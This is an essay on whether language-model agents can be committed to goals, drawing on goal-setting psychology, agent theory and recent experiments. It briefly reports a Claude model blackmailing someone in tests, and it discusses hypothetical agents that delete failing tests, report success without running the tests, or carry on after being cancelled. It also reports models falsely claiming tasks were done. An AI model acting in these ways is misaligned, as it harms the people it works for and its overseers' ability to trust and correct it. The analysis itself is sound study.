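An agent might keep a fund's money in the right stocks for 30 quarters while everyone around it argues for other ones. Two people can agree that it did this and still disagree about whether it was committed to its goal. In a person, commitment combines several things that usually occur together. A model may have some of them without the others, so it helps to consider each separately.

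### What commitment consists of

If the assembly worker is committed to making 20 units an hour, he has accepted the goal, he keeps to it when he is tempted to do something else, and he works to reach it. He also cares whether he reaches it, and he could have refused it.

Taking on a goal has a fairly clear meaning for a model, which can restate the goal, plan for it and start on the plan. Its actions may still show that it is working toward something else, like the worker who privately aims for 17. Keeping a goal despite competing goals has an even clearer meaning, because the experiments on goal drift measured it directly.

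Researchers can also measure effort, but it is harder to interpret. A worker who speeds up gets tired, so his extra effort suggests that he values the goal. A model doesn't tire in this way, and how long it reasons depends partly on a setting that the user or developer chooses. If an agent checks a table nine times, the reason may be a high setting rather than commitment to the goal.

Caring about the outcome has no agreed meaning for a model. A model can write that it is disappointed, but this is weak evidence that it cares, because it learned how disappointed people express themselves from people's writing. Refusal is more complicated, because models do turn down some requests, for varying reasons.

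### Two questionnaire items put to a model

A person scores lower on the five-item commitment scale if they agree that it wouldn't take much to make them abandon the goal, or that they don't care whether they reach it.

A researcher could interrupt a coding agent halfway through a job and ask it to rate two statements, one saying that it would easily abandon the goal and one about whether it cares about reaching it. If the agent disagrees with the first, she can check its answer by sending increasingly insistent requests for other work and noting which one makes it switch. This test doesn't work for the second statement, because an agent that cares and one that only acts as if it cares would behave the same way. Psychologists largely trust people's own answers to statements about caring.

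Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, put a similar question to five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked how motivated each model was, from 0 to 100, to do each of about 1,300 tasks. When they asked twice, the two sets of ratings correlated at .88 on average. When a model consistently chose one of two tasks, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average. Ratings also correlated at .33 to .41 with another model's assessment of how well the work was done.

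The models also rated separate aspects of their motivation, and these ratings formed two groups. One combined interest, value and challenge, and the other combined mastery and fear. The groups look rather like attractiveness and expectancy in Hollenbeck and Klein's model of commitment.

Other results suggest that the models were partly imitating how people talk. They reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which a language model can't do. Promising them $1,000 raised their ratings, although they had no way to receive it. The link between their ratings and performance may also come from the choice of tasks. One task was to count to a billion, and a model could report low motivation for it and do it badly without either causing the other.

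Telling models that a task was meaningless made their work worse, while promises and encouragement had mixed effects. Nahum and colleagues conclude only that models behave as if they had motivation.

### Whose goal it is

Locke and Latham argued in 2002 that machines have no goals of their own, and that the goals people attribute to them belong to their builders. They were criticizing control theory, which explains motivation as closing a gap between a target and the current state, as a thermostat does. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, that is because someone in the house wants a warm room, not because the thermostat does.

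Their view also applies naturally to language models. A company trains a model to follow instructions, and a manager tells it to make a table. If the table is wrong, she is embarrassed in front of her board and the company may lose a customer, but the model apparently loses nothing. Calling the model committed would then be a loose way of saying that the manager has a goal and the company built a reliable tool for reaching it.

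Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meanings only if certain kinds of intention are behind them, and that models can't plausibly have such intentions. If they are right, an agent that writes "I'll fix the tests" hasn't even expressed an intention to fix them.

However, the goals that best describe a model's behavior aren't always its builders' goals. In tests by Kutasov and colleagues, a Claude model sometimes blackmailed someone to advance its assigned goal, although Anthropic was trying to prevent such behavior. This differs from a faulty thermostat overheating a room, because the thermostat doesn't look for another way to heat the room when someone unplugs the heater, though Locke and Latham could call both malfunctions.

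The argument also cannot depend only on where a goal came from. The assembly worker's goal of 20 units came from his supervisor, and Latham spent years showing that people commit to such goals. The argument has to be that machines have no motives. That was easy to accept about thermostats, but whether it is true of language models is the question in dispute.

### Commitment as a persistent goal

In *Intention is choice with commitment*, the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque (1990) had already defined commitment through principles meant both as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. They drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who distinguished intentions from desires. A person can want many incompatible things, but once she intends one of them, she stops reconsidering the others at every step.

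The central idea is the persistent goal. An agent *x* has a persistent goal that *p* if

1. *x* has chosen that *p* will be true later,
2. *x* believes that *p* is not true now, and
3. *x* will not give up this choice before believing either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be.

Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate this in logical notation, which in slightly simplified form is

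P-GOAL(*x*, *p*) = CHOOSE(*x*, LATER *p*) ∧ BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE[BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, ALWAYS ¬*p*), ¬CHOOSE(*x*, LATER *p*)].

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and BEFORE requires the first thing in the brackets to happen before the second.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to repair a payroll program so that all 200 of its tests pass. The agent runs the tests and finds 12 failures, so it has evidence that *p* is false. It writes a plan and starts work. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) treats such plans and queued tool calls as the modern counterpart of intentions. The agent behaves as the definition requires if it tries another repair after the first one fails, or if it ignores a colleague's request for a new logo. The definition allows it to stop when all 200 tests pass, or when it finds that one of them needs a server that no longer exists.

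This version of commitment doesn't involve feelings, and a researcher can test much of it from the agent's record. But it leaves out effort. The computer scientist Munindar Singh pointed out in 1992 that under the original theory, an agent's goal could come about without the agent doing anything. The coding agent could keep "make the tests pass" on its list forever and never open a file. Creel and colleagues added the assumption that agents don't put things off indefinitely. An agent could satisfy that assumption and still do much less than it is capable of, as most models did in Everitt and colleagues' tests.

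The result also depends on how one describes the goal. If the agent deletes the 12 failing tests, it reaches the goal "all tests pass" but not the goal of a working payroll program. If it reports success without running the tests, a researcher may be unable to tell whether it dropped the goal or wrongly believed it had finished.

A more serious problem arises if the manager cancels the repair. The tests still fail and the agent could still fix them, so under the strict definition a committed agent would carry on. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) calls this fanatical commitment and contrasts it with relativized commitment, which the agent may also drop when a condition the commitment depends on no longer holds. For an instructed agent, the obvious condition is that the manager still wants the work done.

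Most people would want an AI system to have the relativized kind of commitment. But the condition under which it may drop a goal must be chosen carefully, because an agent that may quit whenever the work gets tedious is hardly committed. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) notes that Cohen and Levesque did not analyze these "other reasons" for abandoning a goal.

### A character who has the goal

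Another view is that the commitment belongs to a character the model plays. When an actor plays a soldier who would die to hold a bridge, the audience can describe the soldier's commitment without supposing that the actor shares it. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes describing dialogue agents in this way, which lets people use ordinary psychological words without attributing to the models human characteristics they lack.

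The role-play view fits how developers train models. Before a model becomes an assistant, it learns to continue all kinds of text, including stories. Anthropic gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. To write what David does next, the model has to represent what he wants and what Linda believes. On this view, a helpful assistant is one more character whose behavior the model can predict. This would also explain why several models switched from one goal to its opposite as soon as researchers rewrote the system prompt.

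Shanahan and colleagues add that a model may not be playing a single character. In a game of twenty questions, a model can answer as if it had an object in mind without having picked one. If the user gives up and asks for the answer several times, the model may name different objects, each consistent with its earlier replies. A model's goal could likewise be unsettled until it writes down a plan.

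Comparing a model to an actor is less reassuring once the model has tools, because an agent playing a determined programmer can delete a real database, while a soldier on stage carries an unloaded gun. Whether the determination belongs to the model or to its character hardly matters for predicting the damage. It is also unclear whether a model has anything comparable to an actor's life and wishes outside the play.

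The view does raise a useful question about what could be committed. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people interact with virtual entities, each tied to the memory of one conversation. If so, an agent's commitment to the payroll repair would belong to that conversation and not to the model, which might be doing thousands of other jobs at the same time. The commitment could outlast the session only if the agent's notes carried it over.

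### Goals as the best prediction

Interpretationists think that a system has a goal if ascribing one to it is the best way to make sense of its behavior. Suppose a colleague wants to know what the coding agent will do tonight when it finds that a software library is missing. She can't work this out from the billions of numbers inside the model. But if she assumes that the agent is trying to make the tests pass, she will predict that it looks for a substitute, and she will probably be right. On this view, having a goal consists in being predictable in this way.

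The usual objection is that this sets too low a bar for having a goal, since a thermostat's behavior also makes sense if one says it is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have attitudes and doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. An interpretationist can also reply that we can learn as much about a thermostat from its switch as from attributing a goal to it, but that there is often no practical way to understand a coding agent without attributing goals.

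Interpretationism also handles the case of the deleted tests well. If the agent deletes them, "get a report with no failures" predicts its behavior better than "make the payroll program work", so that is the goal to ascribe. On this view, we should also stop ascribing an assigned goal when it no longer predicts the agent's behavior well. For example, someone who predicted GPT-4o mini's trades from its assigned goal would often have been wrong after other goals had influenced it for a while.

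In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether models have the internal representations and stable dispositions to act that genuine beliefs and desires would seem to require. They argue that models satisfy key conditions of several theories of representation, but they consider the overall evidence inconclusive. A model could represent the state of the payroll program very accurately without having anything that counts as a desire to repair it.

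### Whether a model only complies

Erez suspected that students in experiments pursued assigned goals because they were going along with the experimenter. The same suspicion is harder to dismiss for a model, because developers train models to follow instructions. An agent that keeps to a goal through 30 quarters of pressure may be obeying its instructions without being committed to the goal.

Deci's group tested for mere obedience by leaving students free to stop, which is difficult to copy with a model. A researcher could tell the model that it is now free to do what it likes, but it may treat that as another instruction and guess what she wants. If she deletes the request from its context, she may remove the goal along with the pressure, whereas the assembly worker still remembers his goal of 20 units after he leaves work.

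A researcher can test the narrower question of whether an agent works carefully only when it expects someone to check the result, or for as long as it has reason to think the manager wants the work. The second is close to relativized commitment. To distinguish them, she could keep the instruction the same and vary what the agent learns about checking, provided it doesn't suspect a test. If it worked equally well whether or not it expected a check, it would differ in an important respect from a worker who slows down when his supervisor leaves. This still wouldn't show the willing dedication that Van Lill and colleagues consider part of commitment.

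A model's agreement might seem to mean more if the model sometimes refuses. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent tomorrow morning. They use "commitment" to mean a debt rather than persistence, which is Cohen and Levesque's sense. The agent owes the user an action within a certain time unless something releases it. Someone who promises a reminder still owes it even if he has stopped caring about it.

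In one condition, the models had no tools and no information about what they could do after the conversation. They could not send a reminder, so they should have declined or suggested another way to get one. Four fairly small open-weight models instead made an empty promise or claimed to have done the job in 45.9% of their responses. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, though it also judged its own replies.

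Such easy agreement is poor evidence that a model has accepted a goal. In Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent can't intend something it believes impossible, and these models either had false beliefs about themselves or agreed without considering whether they could do what they agreed to.

Their refusals also depended heavily on wording. A short paragraph stating what the models couldn't do cut the small models' failures nearly in half. An explicit rule to call the right tool or say no removed most failures but also made the models turn down more requests they could have carried out.

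All of these refusals concern ability. A model that declines a task because it objects to the task gives somewhat better evidence of selectivity, since it is responding to what the task involves. Its objections come from training, but that doesn't make them its developers' objections, just as a person's objections don't belong to their parents because they come partly from upbringing. Stronger evidence would show that a model's objections are stable across many wordings and settings, and that accepting a task leads it to do better work.

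### Models left to choose their own goals

Researchers can also let a model pick its own goal. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. In each of 144 rounds, the player freely chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe, then learned whether the guess was right. A surprise test at the end covered all six potions. Many people learned several recipes, though they received no extra reward for doing so.

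The researchers also used a fishing game that psychologists had designed to study goal commitment. The player fills nets with crab, octopus or fish, and scores a point for each full net. Each round offers a different amount of each animal, and switching to another kind empties the net. Suppose a net holds 33 animals and already contains 20 crabs. If crabs now come at 1.3 a round, finishing the net takes ten more rounds. If fish come at 5.5 a round, filling it with fish takes six, so the player should switch to fish.

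The table shows average results from both games. A persistence score of 0 is best, and a higher score means the player stuck with the current animal for too long. Centaur is a model trained on psychology experiments to imitate people.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the same potion as in the last round | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
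| Brewed the chosen potion correctly | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Correct on the surprise test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Persistence in the fishing game | 3.2 | 2.5 | 4.6 | Could not calculate | 2.7 | −1.7 |
| Nets filled | 38.6 | 39.0 | 36.7 | Not reported | 34.1 | 20.1 |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe that worked and brewed it repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept choosing a potion it almost never managed to brew, and in every run that potion was the first on the list. A preference that depends on list order is unlikely to be a goal of the model's own. GPT-5's behavior also has a simpler explanation. Because the rules describe how to fill the flask, it may have repeated a successful recipe as a guess at what the experimenters wanted, which would mean it was complying even when it was free to choose.

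These results partly support Locke and Latham, but they don't hold for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro spread its choices widely and learned nearly all the recipes. The settings also mattered. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and asking the models to reason step by step reduced Qwen3's repetition from 94% to 69% but increased GPT-5's. Newer models don't necessarily choose more like people. GPT-5.4, playing on a web page as people had, tended to repeat the same choices whether or not they worked.

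A claim that a language model is committed has to specify the goal, because a model can persist with a means at the expense of the goal it was assigned. In the fishing game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its first choice of animal in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those 10. It was the most persistent player, but its instructions were to score as many points as possible, and the choice of animal was only a means to that. Molinaro and colleagues report that it filled fewer nets than people did.

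People also stuck with a poor choice for too long, and Gemini 2.5 Pro resembled them on all three measures in this game. However, the original data were public, and the researchers could not rule out that the model had trained on them.

### When the word is safe to use

A writer can safely say that an agent kept to a particular goal for a stated time despite particular distractions, and can shorten this to "committed" if they explain the term. Cohen and Levesque's definition is also usable if the writer names the goal and says what would release the agent from it. Chalmers uses "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" when describing language models, and a writer who wanted to signal caution could similarly use "quasi-commitment".

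Using the word "commitment" for a model is misleading when it implies that the rest of the human concept applies. A developer who reads that participation can raise people's commitment might have an agent help set its own targets and expect it to try harder. In people, participation is thought to work through things like a sense of fairness or the feeling that the goal is theirs, and nobody has shown that models have either. If the agent did better work after such a discussion, the information shared in it could be the whole reason.

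Saying that a model "merely complies" can also assume too much. The phrase is accurate if it means only that the model does what it is told. But a worker who merely complies usually has some unspoken reluctance, such as a wish to go home or a private opinion that 17 units is plenty. Using the phrase for a model can imply a similar reluctance, which the model may not have.
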